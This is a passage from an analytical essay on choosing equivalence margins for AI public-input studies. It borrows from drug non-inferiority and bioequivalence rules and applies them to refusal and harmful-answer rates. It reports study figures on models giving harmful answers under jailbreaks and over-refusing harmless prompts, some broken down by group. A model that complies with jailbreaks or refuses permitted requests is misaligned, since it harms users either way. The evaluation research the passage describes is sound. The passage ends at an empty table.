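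Someone still has to choose between 55% and 60%, but a lay panel can discuss a win rate more easily than a rubric score. Hitzig and colleagues don't propose a margin, and their data would tend to distort one. They attribute the weak predictions at small gaps partly to noise in the rubrics and partly to real ambiguity about what participants want. A noisier rubric flattens the curve and makes the calculated margin larger, so a poor measure would get a more lenient test. The win rates also leave out ties, which an anchor study would need to count because people who ranked two responses equally saw no difference that mattered to them.

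A participant reading sample responses is unlikely to spot a change that affects one conversation in 10,000 or that harms someone outside the conversation. Where such effects are possible, a margin based on what participants notice will be too wide.

### Variation between repeat runs

A usable margin has to be larger than the differences that chance alone produces. Organizers can measure those by running the same menu several times with new participants. Suppose five runs with about 500 people each put support for a rule at 60, 63, 61, 58 and 63%. The standard deviation of these results is 2.1 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 3.0 points.

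If the organizer then compares one run on each of two menus, the 90% interval will extend about 4.9 points on either side of the observed difference (1.645 × 3.0). The comparison could not show equivalence with a margin below 4.9 points, even if the two results were identical. With four runs on each menu, that minimum falls to about 2.5 points.

Repeat runs therefore give a lower limit for the margin, and that limit depends on how much data the organizer collects, but they can't show that a difference is harmless. If support moves by 3 points by chance, that is no reason to think a 6-point difference is unimportant. An organizer who widens the margin to match a noisy process makes it easier for that process to pass as equivalent.

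The limit can come close to the margin, as it did in one study of model training. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text among their internal components. Researchers trained one design twice, changing only the random seed, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by 0.013 between the two runs. That difference is about two-thirds of 0.02, the strictest margin in the study. Five of the ten pairs of designs passed at 0.02, and all ten passed at 0.03 and 0.05.

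The study also included a negative control, a design that should fail the equivalence test. Its loss differed from that of the best alternative by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so it fails at a margin of 0.03 but would have passed at 0.05. Comparing designs that are known to differ can therefore show that a margin is too wide, which repeat runs cannot do.

Some researchers set the margin directly from measured variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compared two tools for reading information inside language models, set a margin of 0.03 by doubling an observed tolerance of 0.015. This makes the margin larger than the noise, but it isn't based on how large a difference would matter.

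The repeats must also include the kind of random variation that matters for the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) based its equivalence tests on the averages of three runs, which differed only because the servers did not always return the same output. The runs varied so little that one effect measured more than 30 standard deviations, a figure the paper warns readers not to take at face value. A lower limit based on such runs would be far too low for a claim about new questions or new people.

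The opposite problem arises when a generator writes a new menu each time. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examined scoring rubrics written by language models, which are comparable to menus. When the researchers drew several rubrics per task from the same model instead of one, the average results on the hard tasks fell from 71.0 to 63.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 96.0 to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 98.0 to 82.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeat runs on a fixed menu can't detect this between-menu variation. An organizer who compares two generators using one menu from each may therefore find a 10-point difference that has nothing to do with the generators.

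### A share of a known effect

Drug regulators have the most developed method for deriving a margin. When an effective treatment already exists, giving seriously ill patients a placebo can be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. They use a non-inferiority test, which aims to show that the new drug is not worse by more than the margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two margins in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M1 is the entire effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 is still better than a placebo. M2, which is smaller, is the part of that effect that patients could acceptably lose, and setting it requires clinical judgment.

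The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a numerical example in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). Suppose past trials show that the existing drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 units (95% interval). The cautious choice for M1 is the lower end, 10. A margin of 4 then preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of the benefit.

An organizer of public input could follow the same steps. Suppose several studies have replaced a research team's statements with a language model's, and support for the rules that appear on both menus moved by an average of 11 points, with an interval from 8 to 14. Changing the generator is then known to move support by at least 8 points, so 8 takes the place of M1. Ruling out a difference of 8 would show only that two menus differ by less than a complete change of generator, so the organizer could keep half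 of that, which gives a margin of 4.

The analogy with M1 in medicine is loose, because M1 is a benefit and a drug that loses all of it is useless. The 8 points here are a disturbance, and a shift of that size has no particular consequence. A closer parallel would be the benefit of consulting people at all. In Chooi and colleagues' simulations on healthcare, the best voting rule beat a random pick from the pool by 0.0079 in critical epsilon, and keeping half of that benefit gives a margin of about 0.004. The margin of 0.02 considered earlier was larger than the whole benefit, so random choice passed.

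The EMA draft accepts a preserved share as a safeguard when the aim is to show that a drug works at all, but not as enough on its own to call a loss of benefit clinically acceptable. If the existing drug has a very large effect, losing a large part of it may still harm patients. The same objection applies to menus. If changing the generator moved support by 30 points, a margin of half that would allow a 15-point shift, which could overturn most majorities.

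EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, also objected to M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of the share subjective and probably often poorly understood, and asked the agency to require only M1 as proof that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version gave no new definition of M2. Half is a common choice in examples, including the hypothetical one here, but there is no arithmetic reason to prefer it to a third or two-thirds.

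Past effects may not carry over either. The FDA warns that if the existing drug did not work in a particular trial, showing that the new drug is close to it does not show that the new drug works. Inattentive participants create the same risk in public input, because people who click at random will give similar answers on any two menus. Adding a third menu that is known to shift answers would show whether the study could have detected a difference.

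### Convention

Many AI papers use a margin that looks modest and resembles what others have used. Four papers show the range. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues had 47 people rate how far ten models' answers departed from expert ones in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues asked 11 listeners to compare sound settings chosen by a small model and a larger one in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026). In Kim, Zouhar and colleagues' *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), professional translators scored machine translations. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a test of whether language models can stand in for human survey respondents.

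| Paper | Margin | Share of the scale | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aledhari and colleagues | 5 percentage points, with checks at 3 and 7 | 5% | About a tenth of the gap between two groups of models |
| Stylianou and colleagues | 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 6.25% | Stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44) |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 points out of 100, with results also at 5 and 7 | 3% | About 0.2 standard deviations, and below the usual disagreement between raters |
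| *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* | 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1% | Described as typical |

The largest of these margins, as a share of the scale, is about six times the smallest. None of the papers studied a public-input process or justified its margin by citing a decision that a 5-point or quarter-point difference would change.

The reasons are also weaker than they look. Aledhari and colleagues compare their 5 points with a gap of 30 to 48 points found in the same data. But for professional knowledge the gap in their results is only 19 points, and 5 points is about a quarter of that. Stylianou and colleagues justify 0.25 as stricter than a rule of thumb, which doesn't explain why 0.25 is the right margin. Their 90% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models pass at 0.25 but would have failed at 0.20.

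Kim and colleagues give the best example of what a conventional margin can miss. They gave translators some documents produced by a single translation system and others stitched together from several systems. The scores for the two kinds of document were equivalent within 3 points. Yet when raters saw matched passages and had to say which came from one consistent translator, they picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring method gives people no way to record the inconsistency they can see. A smaller margin wouldn't have solved that problem, because the incoherent documents scored slightly higher, but an anchor question would at least have revealed it.

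Margins based on standard deviations are especially problematic for support shares. When 60% of people support a rule, individual yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A margin of half a standard deviation would be about 24 points, which would treat 60% and 40% support as equivalent. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* also suggests a margin of 0.05 for standardized effects, or about 2.4 points here. Lakens's chapter recommends setting margins in the original units, partly because a standardized margin depends on the spread in the sample.

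The field of public input on AI has not settled on a conventional margin. If it had, studies would be comparable, and organizers would have less room to choose a number that suits them.

### What the budget can detect

An organizer can also start from the number of participants the project can afford and calculate the smallest margin that the study is likely to meet. With 500 people per menu and support near 60%, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. If the menus make no difference, the study has an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 9 points. With 2,000 people per menu, a margin of 4.5 points gives the same chance.

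These figures are useful for planning, but neither establishes how large a difference matters. An organizer who adopted them as margins would ignore a 6-point shift in the small study and count it as important in the large one, although the rule and its consequences were the same. The EMA draft says that if a feasible trial can't rule out a relevant difference, the researchers should acknowledge that and not define "an arbitrary achievable margin".

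A better use of the calculation is to describe what a study could rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, reports the smallest margin at which each result it expected to be null would pass. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence based on them. In one replication the bound was 0.427, wider than any margin the researchers thought defensible, and they advise treating that result as inconclusive. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends a related check at the planning stage, which is to calculate the smallest effect that could reach significance and ask whether an effect of that size is plausible.

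Sample size is a better basis for the margin when the purpose is to check someone else's finding. Lakens's chapter describes the "small telescopes" approach, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. Suppose a study with 250 people per menu reported that a language model's menu raised support for a rule. With support near 50%, the study had a 33% chance of detecting a shift of about 6.8 points. A larger study that rules out a rise of that size would show that any real effect was too small for the original study to detect reliably. The 33% is arbitrary, as Lakens acknowledges, and a shift of 5 points might still matter to the developer.

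### An order of preference

The organizer should first try to derive the margin from the decision, because saying that two menus gave the same result usually means that the choice of menu made no difference to what happened next. People's judgment is the better basis when the outcome is a text or a set of model responses and no clear adoption rule exists. If both methods give a number for the same quantity, the organizer should use the smaller one to avoid ignoring a difference that matters on either ground.

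A share of a known effect ranks third as a source for the margin and is mainly useful for setting an upper limit. A margin as large as the gap between a careful process and an arbitrary one is too wide, whatever its justification. Convention ranks fourth, as a fallback for exploratory work. Repeat runs rank fifth and the budget last, although every organizer needs both to find out whether the study can support the claim.

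In the hypothetical figures used here, the adoption rule gave a margin of 3 points, which is below the upper limit of 4 points, half of a known generator effect. With one run on each menu, the smallest margin at which the comparison could pass is 4.9 points. Four runs on each would lower that to 2.5. The organizer should therefore pay for more runs, preferably more than four on each menu, because a minimum of 2.5 leaves little room for any observed difference. If the organizer can't afford them, it can publish the interval without claiming equivalence.

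The strongest argument against this order is that a derived margin may be less trustworthy than a conventional one. An organizer chooses which decision to consider, which pilot to rely on and how many changed rules to tolerate, so could reach almost any number while appearing rigorous. A developer might arrive at 3, 5 or 8 points for the same rule. A common margin of 5 points would be crude, but everyone would know what it meant, and results from different companies would be comparable.

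Experts do at least seem able to set a number. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers a guided procedure for choosing a smallest effect size of interest, and most were able to choose one. Agreeing on a number is harder, and Riesthuis and colleagues propose a framework based on consensus. The objection is also somewhat weaker if the organizer has to publish the derivation and someone independent approves it before data collection.

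A more radical alternative is to report results for a range of margins instead of just one. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. The tests use e-values, a measure of evidence that tends to stay small when the hypothesis under test is true. Researchers can plot the evidence for equivalence at each margin, so a reader who cares about a 3-point difference and one who cares about 8 points can use the same plot.

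Such a plot would be a good addition to any report, because it would make it harder to get a desired result by choosing a favorable margin. But a developer still has to decide whether to use the constitution, and the plot can't show how large a difference is acceptable for that decision. The organizer should therefore derive a margin for the decision in advance, and also report the result at a 5-point margin so that readers can compare it with other studies.

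## Whether refusals and other high-stakes rules need tighter margins

A margin that suits one rule may be too wide for another. A chatbot that adds an unwanted disclaimer to a political answer wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but one that gives a suicidal person instructions for suicide may contribute to a death. The second case seems to need a stricter test, which can mean stronger evidence, a smaller margin or a different kind of limit. Each of these protects against a different mistake.

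### The argument from the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

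The same reasoning applies to a claim that two menus gave the same result. Let *p* be the probability that the outcomes differ by enough to matter. Making the claim has the lower expected cost only if

*p* × (cost of a false claim) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of wrongly withholding the claim)

If making a false claim is 19 times as bad as withholding a true one, the claim is justified only when *p*, the probability that it is false, is below 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A statistical test's error rate differs from *p*, but lowering it also requires stronger evidence.

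Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others, much as an organizer can publish an interval without claiming equivalence. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas strengthened his answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that scientists make such judgments long before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists counted different numbers of tumors on the same slides of rat livers. Counting borderline cases as tumors risks overregulation, while leaving them out risks harm to health.

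Evaluators of AI models also have to choose which answers count as harmful, even if they publish an interval. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a technique for speeding up language models makes them more willing to answer harmful requests. On one model, human annotators found a rise of 13.6 percentage points if they counted only clearly harmful answers, and 17.0 points if they also counted partial ones.

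Rudner's argument is about how strong the evidence must be, so it supports a lower error rate more directly than a smaller margin. The case for a smaller margin depends on how much harm each additional bad answer does. The developer who would act on 20,000 unwanted disclaimers in a million answers had a margin of 2 percentage points. If the same developer would tolerate only 1,000 additional harmful answers in a million, the margin is 0.1 percentage points.

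This reasoning applies to the model's behavior, but often not to public support for a rule. If 88% of people support a rule against helping with biological weapons and the developer requires only 60%, a 10-point drop wouldn't change the rule or how the developer applies it, however serious the subject. A high-stakes rule therefore needs a tighter margin on support only if a small shift in support would change one of those things.

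### What drug regulators do

Drug regulators already use tighter limits where small differences are dangerous. A company seeking to sell a generic drug usually gives the generic and the original to volunteers and measures how much of each reaches the blood. Under the standard limits, the two count as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages lies between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetric for ratios, since 1/0.80 is 1.25. Paixao, Garcia Arieta and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence*, explain that the limits come from the assumption that a 20% difference usually has no clinical importance.

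For some drugs, such as the immunosuppressant tacrolimus, a dose can fail if it is slightly too low and poison the patient if it is slightly too high. Regulators call these narrow therapeutic index drugs and usually treat 10% as the largest acceptable difference. The EMA's limits for them are 90.00 to 111.11% (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*). These limits apply to total exposure to the drug, and to its peak level in the blood when the peak is especially important.

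The US approach adjusts the limits to each drug. Jiang's FDA training slides, *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, give examples. If the original drug's level in the same person varies by 5% from one dose to the next, the limits are 94.87 to 105.41%. At 10% variation they are 90.02 to 111.08%, and at 20% they are 81.17 to 123.20%. The generic must also meet the ordinary limits, and its level must not vary too much more than the original's. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) keeps this approach and recommends giving each volunteer both products more than once so that the company can measure the variation. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) now sets out the method.

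The FDA scales the limits to the variation that patients already experience on the original drug, and never lets them exceed the ordinary range. This is different from widening a margin because a study is noisy.

Whether a drug gets tighter limits depends on how readily a small change in dose causes harm, not on how serious the disease is. Jiang lists two epilepsy drugs for which too low a dose can lead to treatment failure. The FDA classes carbamazepine, whose toxic dose is about 2.5 times its effective dose, as a narrow-range drug, but not lamotrigine, for which the ratio is about 10. Before calling a rule high-stakes, an organizer could ask how readily a small change to it would cause harm.

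Repeated comparisons under the drug rules can also lead to what Liu and colleagues call "biocreep", in which several generics each match the original but don't match one another. If one generic delivers 92% as much of a drug as the original and another delivers 109%, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 18% more. Likewise, two menus that are each within 3 points of a reference menu can be almost 6 points apart. If an organizer compares each year's menu only with the previous year's, the drift from the original has no limit, so comparing with the original every year is safer for a high-stakes rule.

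Tighter limits make studies larger and more expensive. On the logarithmic scale that regulators use for ratios, the EMA's narrow band is a little under half as wide as the ordinary one, so a study of two identical products needs about 4.5 times as many volunteers to meet it. Paixao and colleagues warn that this makes drugs held to the narrow band less attractive to generic manufacturers and may leave patients with fewer treatments.

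### Refusals can go wrong in two directions

A model can err by refusing a harmless request or by helping with a harmful one, and a single refusal rate mixes the two errors. Suppose a test has 500 harmless prompts and 500 harmful ones, and a new constitution leads the model to refuse 50 more of the harmless prompts and 50 fewer of the harmful ones. The overall refusal rate doesn't change, so the new model would pass any margin, although it is worse in both respects.

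Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

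That correlation compares different models, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off when someone changes a single model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a trade-off with one change to a model but not with another. The models they tested send each piece of text through a few of many component networks, and running fewer components makes them faster. Running fewer components in Qwen1.5-MoE raised harmful answers by 18.4 points when the prompt included a jailbreak (text meant to stop the model from refusing), while refusals of safe prompts fell from 24.0% to 18.8%. Compressing the same model with a different method lowered harmful answers by 8.5 points and left refusals of safe prompts almost unchanged, at 23.6%. An organizer can't infer either change from the other and needs to measure both.

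Each error can then have its own limit. For harmful answers, a non-inferiority test is often a better fit than a symmetric margin, because a fall in harmful answers is welcome. The EMA draft uses the same one-sided test for drug safety, where the aim is to rule out an unacceptably large increase in risk. An organizer might declare, for example, that the model trained on the second menu's result must meet two conditions:

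- Harmful answers rise by less than 0.5 points.
- Refusals of harmless requests rise by less than 3 points.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues developed a fix for the weakened refusals and tested it on 889 new requests, with a limit of 3 points on the rise in harmful answers. The rise was 0.6 points on one model, 0.8 on another and 2.6 on a third. The third model failed because its interval extended past the limit, and tests of this kind require the whole interval to stay below it.

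Passing two one-sided tests shows that the second model is not much worse, but the menus could still have given different results. For example, harmful answers could have dropped from 10% to 1%. An organizer who wants to claim that the results are the same also needs a lower limit, which can be looser than the upper one, such as −2 points compared with +0.5. With those limits, an interval from −1.0 to 0.3 would pass and one from −0.3 to 1.0 would fail, whereas a symmetric margin of 2 points would pass both.

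The EMA draft allows regulators to weigh a drug's other advantages once a trial has demonstrated them, but it doesn't accept assumed advantages as a reason to set a wider margin when planning the trial. The same policy would suit refusals, so an expected gain in helpfulness wouldn't justify a wider margin for harmful answers. If the model does refuse fewer harmless requests, the organizer can report that, and the developer can decide that it is worth a few more harmful answers, without anyone calling the two results equivalent.

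### Small rates and large margins

Five points may be a reasonable margin for support shares but is usually far too large for rare events. Suppose two models trained on the results of different menus each answer 1,000 harmful requests. The first gives harmful answers to 1% of them and the second to 3%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 1.0 to 3.0 points, which is inside a 5-point margin, so the models count as equivalent. Yet the second gives three times as many harmful answers, and the 90% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 5.4.

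Published tests have the same problem. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points for every model and type of prompt. Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 46.6% of requests under one jailbreak, so 3 points is a small relative change for that model. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.2% under a different jailbreak, and a rise to 3.1%, about fifteen times as many, would still be within the margin.

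One remedy is a relative margin, which limits the ratio of the two rates, as drug regulators do, but ratios can also mislead. The table shows three hypothetical changes.

| Harmful answers, before and after | Rise in points | Ratio | Additional harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.03% | 0.02 | 3.0 | 200 |
| 1% and 3% | 2 | 3.0 | 20,000 |
| 40% and 44% | 4 | 1.1 | 40,000 |

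All three changes fall within a margin of 5 points. A relative limit of 1.5 would reject the first two and accept the third, which adds the most harmful answers. A relative margin takes the existing rate as acceptable and scales with it, so it allows the largest absolute increases in the models that already behave worst. It also can't be used when the starting rate is zero, and Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 0.00% for one of their models.

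Relative margins are also sensitive to labeling errors. Researchers usually have another language model judge which answers are harmful. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. True rates of 1% and 3% then appear as 2.8% and 4.3%, so a threefold increase looks like a roughly 1.5-fold one because false alarms inflate both rates. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts but differed substantially on harmful answers, where the margin needs to be tightest.

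The answers also differ in how much harm they do. A severity-weighted margin limits the change in a weighted total of the categories' rates, with larger weights for more harmful answers. Suppose a new menu reduces insulting answers from 2.0 to 1.5% but raises answers that help someone build a weapon from 0.01 to 0.03%. The unweighted total falls from 2.01 to 1.53%, but if one answer that helps build a weapon counts as much as 100 insulting answers, the weighted total rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The two changes cancel at a weight of 25, so someone who favors a weight of 20 and someone who favors 100 will disagree about whether the new menu reduced harm.

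I would not base a high-stakes claim on a weighted total alone, because a large enough drop in insults can always offset more help with weapons. A separate absolute limit for the most serious category prevents that. The most defensible margin overall is an absolute one based on how many more harmful answers the developer would tolerate, with the ratio reported next to it. The 5-point margin in the example failed because someone had taken it from support shares. An absolute margin of 0.1 points would have detected the tripling.

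### How small a margin a study can meet

An unchanged model can behave differently from one run to the next. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified models four times each, with the same 472 requests in a different order. The models had no deliberate randomness, but their answers varied slightly because of how graphics processors group calculations. Across 84 comparisons, the rate of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 points. The largest movement was 3.39 points with a second judge and 3.60 on an additional model. Both exceed the study's margin of 3 points, which the researchers say they set after the first two models had run.

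These are the largest of many movements. On Qwen1.5-MoE under the main jailbreak, for example, the four reruns differed from the first run by between −0.64 and 1.06 points. But an organizer with a single run can't know whether it was typical. Under the same jailbreak, all four reruns of the additional model were 1.48 to 3.60 points lower than its first run, so a comparison with the first run alone would have started from an unusually high figure.

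Noise between runs can also exceed a relative margin. In one rerun of GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of harmful answers rose by 2.12 percentage points from 6.6%, an increase of about a third. A relative limit of 1.25 would have rejected the model even though nobody had changed it.

More prompts and more runs reduce this variation. In the reruns, up to 12.5% of the requests changed label. If that many labels flip at random in either direction, the net change in the rate over 472 requests has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 100 times as many requests, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16 points. Reruns of a finished model capture only part of the chance variation in public-input results, because new participants and a new training run add more.

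Rare events set another limit. If a model gives no harmful answers in *n* independent trials, the highest true rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the value of *r* for which

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of *n* trials produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Zero harmful answers in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful answers, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

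Comparing two models takes more responses. If both give harmful answers 1% of the time, a study needs about 1,200 responses per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 1 point. It needs about 4,900 per model for a limit of 0.5 points, and about 122,000 for 0.1 points. Even the largest of these is feasible for small models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated and judged about 7,000 responses in well under an hour on one graphics processor, so the 244,000 needed for two models would take roughly a day. However, the prompts have to be varied, because repeating the same few hundred questions reveals little about other requests.

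Human participants are much harder to recruit. When support is near 60%, showing that two menus agree within 1 point takes about 41,000 people per menu, compared with about 1,600 for a margin of 5 points. Very tight margins are therefore realistic for the behavior of trained models but mostly impractical for votes.

### When nobody can meet the margin

The most serious objection to tight margins is political. If a public-input result has to pass a test that no affordable study can pass, the developer's own rule stays in place on the very questions where the public may most want a say. A developer could insist on a 1-point margin for support, recruit only 1,000 people, and then announce that the public's view was too unstable to use. Drug regulation has a milder version of this problem, since patients stay on the original drug when no generic can meet the limits.

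The organizer can partly address this by applying the tight limit to the model's behavior, where that is practical, and keeping an ordinary decision-based margin for support. The organizer should also say in advance what will happen if the result is inconclusive. The developer could keep its own rule, pay for a larger study, or adopt the parts of the rule that large majorities supported on both menus.

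The same standard could also fairly apply to the developer's rule. Company staff chose its wording from a set of options too, and another team with different drafts might have written something different. If nobody has tested this, there is no more reason to think the developer's rule is stable than to think the public's is.

When the evidence is unclear, it is hard to identify a cautious default, because refusing more often could also harm a person in crisis who may have nowhere else to turn. Rudner's argument that more serious mistakes call for stronger evidence applies to mistaken refusals too.

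### Stricter evidence or separate tests for groups

A lower error rate could provide some of the protection people want from a tighter margin. The EMA draft asks for 95% intervals in equivalence comparisons, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5%. In the earlier example with 62% and 61% support, the 95% interval reaches 5.3 points, which is past the 5-point margin, so the comparison would no longer show equivalence.

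But a lower error rate can't make up for a margin that is too wide. In the example where harmful answers rose from 1 to 3%, even the 99% interval is only about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the result still passes with a 5-point margin. Stronger evidence makes it more certain that the difference is below the margin, but it doesn't show that a difference of that size is harmless. High-stakes rules may need both a tighter margin and a lower error rate.

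A lower error rate also helps when the organizer estimates the margin from the same data. Paixao and colleagues found that limits scaled to a drug's measured variability let through slightly too many products, because the measurement is uncertain. Lowering the nominal error rate from 5% to 4.2% brought the true rate back under 5% in their simulations. A relative margin based on an estimated starting rate could have the same problem, although the right correction would depend on the study.

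Separate tests for affected groups can catch increases in harm that an overall test might miss, even with a tighter margin or stronger evidence. If prompts about one group make up 5% of a test, harmful answers to them can rise by 9 percentage points while the overall rate rises by only 0.45, within a limit of 0.5. Al Hasan and Biswas found large differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall on one benchmark, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the study.

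Testing each group separately multiplies the number of prompts needed, because each group needs about as many as a single overall test would. Requiring every group to pass also makes success less likely. With eight groups and an 80% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing all eight is about 17% if the results are independent. An organizer may have to limit the separate tests to the groups that a rule could harm most.

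### Who gets to call a rule high-stakes

Whichever remedy the organizer chooses, the person who decides which rules it applies to gains influence over the result. A developer who dislikes a popular proposal could label it high-stakes and let it fail a strict test. A developer who wants to keep a risky behavior could label the rule against it ordinary.

Drug regulators haven't settled this question even though they can measure doses and blood levels. Liu and colleagues found no consistent definition of a narrow-range drug across countries, and the EMA decides case by case. Jiang's comparison lists the blood thinner warfarin as an example for the United States, Canada and Japan but not for the EMA. Japan has by far the longest list, with 28 entries, yet applied the ordinary limits of 80 to 125% to all of them. An international guideline is being prepared, and the FDA expects a draft in June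 2027.

Written criteria would still leave less room for abuse than a label alone. They could cover how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how many more people a small change in the model's behavior would affect. A critic could then point out that a developer had treated two similar rules differently. The criteria won't remove the disagreement about values that Rudner identified, since people can agree on an estimate of harm and still disagree about how much to tolerate.

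## Who fixes the margin, and when

In the earlier example of 62% and 59% support, the two results were equivalent at a margin of 7 points and inconclusive at 5. Whoever sets the margin can therefore decide the conclusion. Five parties could plausibly set it: the developer, the convener that runs the process, independent statisticians, a regulator and the participants. Medicine has the longest record of dividing this authority, with mixed results.

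### How medicine divides the job

A company that wants to sell a new drug proposes a margin, and the regulator accepts or rejects it. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Statistical analysis of past trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1 points. The margin was set at half of that lower bound, based on a clinical judgment about how much of the benefit patients could acceptably lose. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, or about one additional death per 95 patients. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

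European industry statisticians called this kind of judgment subjective. Writing on their behalf in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*, Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011) added that it was illogical to demand, only in trials without a placebo group, that a new drug preserve part of an older drug's effect. The FDA kept its definition of the acceptable loss anyway, and it allows some discretion after the results are in. If the interval runs slightly past the acceptable loss but clearly shows that the drug works, reviewers may still decide that the drug preserves enough of the benefit.

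That discretion is easier to accept from a regulator that doesn't sell the drug than from a developer assessing its own public-input result. But regulators can use their judgment too late. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two cases. In the first, two trials compared ximelagatran, a blood thinner, with warfarin, and both met the company's declared margin, a difference of 2 percentage points in strokes and related events. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In the second, EVEREST II, a trial of a heart valve repair that avoids open surgery, also met its declared margin, but the FDA concluded that "non-inferiority is not implied due to the large margin". In both cases, an objection before the trials began could have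 led to a better study.

Most drug trials now report a margin, but many don't explain how they chose it. Of the 232 drug trials that Wangge, Klungel and colleagues examined in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (2010), 97.8% reported the margin and 45.7% explained the choice. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, which covered articles from 2000 to 2015, found an explanation for 115 of 273 margins (42.1%). *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a 2024 review, put the share at about half, compared with 30 to 45% in earlier studies.

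Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024) found a justification for the margin in 62 of 114 trials (54%). Another 28 had too little documentation to tell, so the share among trials they could check was 72%. Among the trials that compared percentages of patients, margins ranged from 0.5 to 37 percentage points, with a median of 8.

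Campbell and Gustafson quote Flacco and colleagues' warning that a claim of non-inferiority is "almost certain with lenient noninferiority margins". *Non-Inferiority Trials* also cites earlier research on heart disease, in which margins were frequently larger than the benefits that treatments had shown in other trials. With margins that large, a new treatment could provide none of the benefit and still pass.

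Patients help set some margins, though less often than clinicians do. In the 62 trials that justified their margins, Totton and colleagues counted 30 justifications that drew on clinicians' judgment and 20 that drew on patients'. They did not measure how much loss the patients were willing to accept.

### What each party knows and wants

No public-input exercise on AI has declared a margin, so the motives in this table are inferences from each party's position.

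| Party | What it knows best | Why it might want a wide margin | Why it might want a narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
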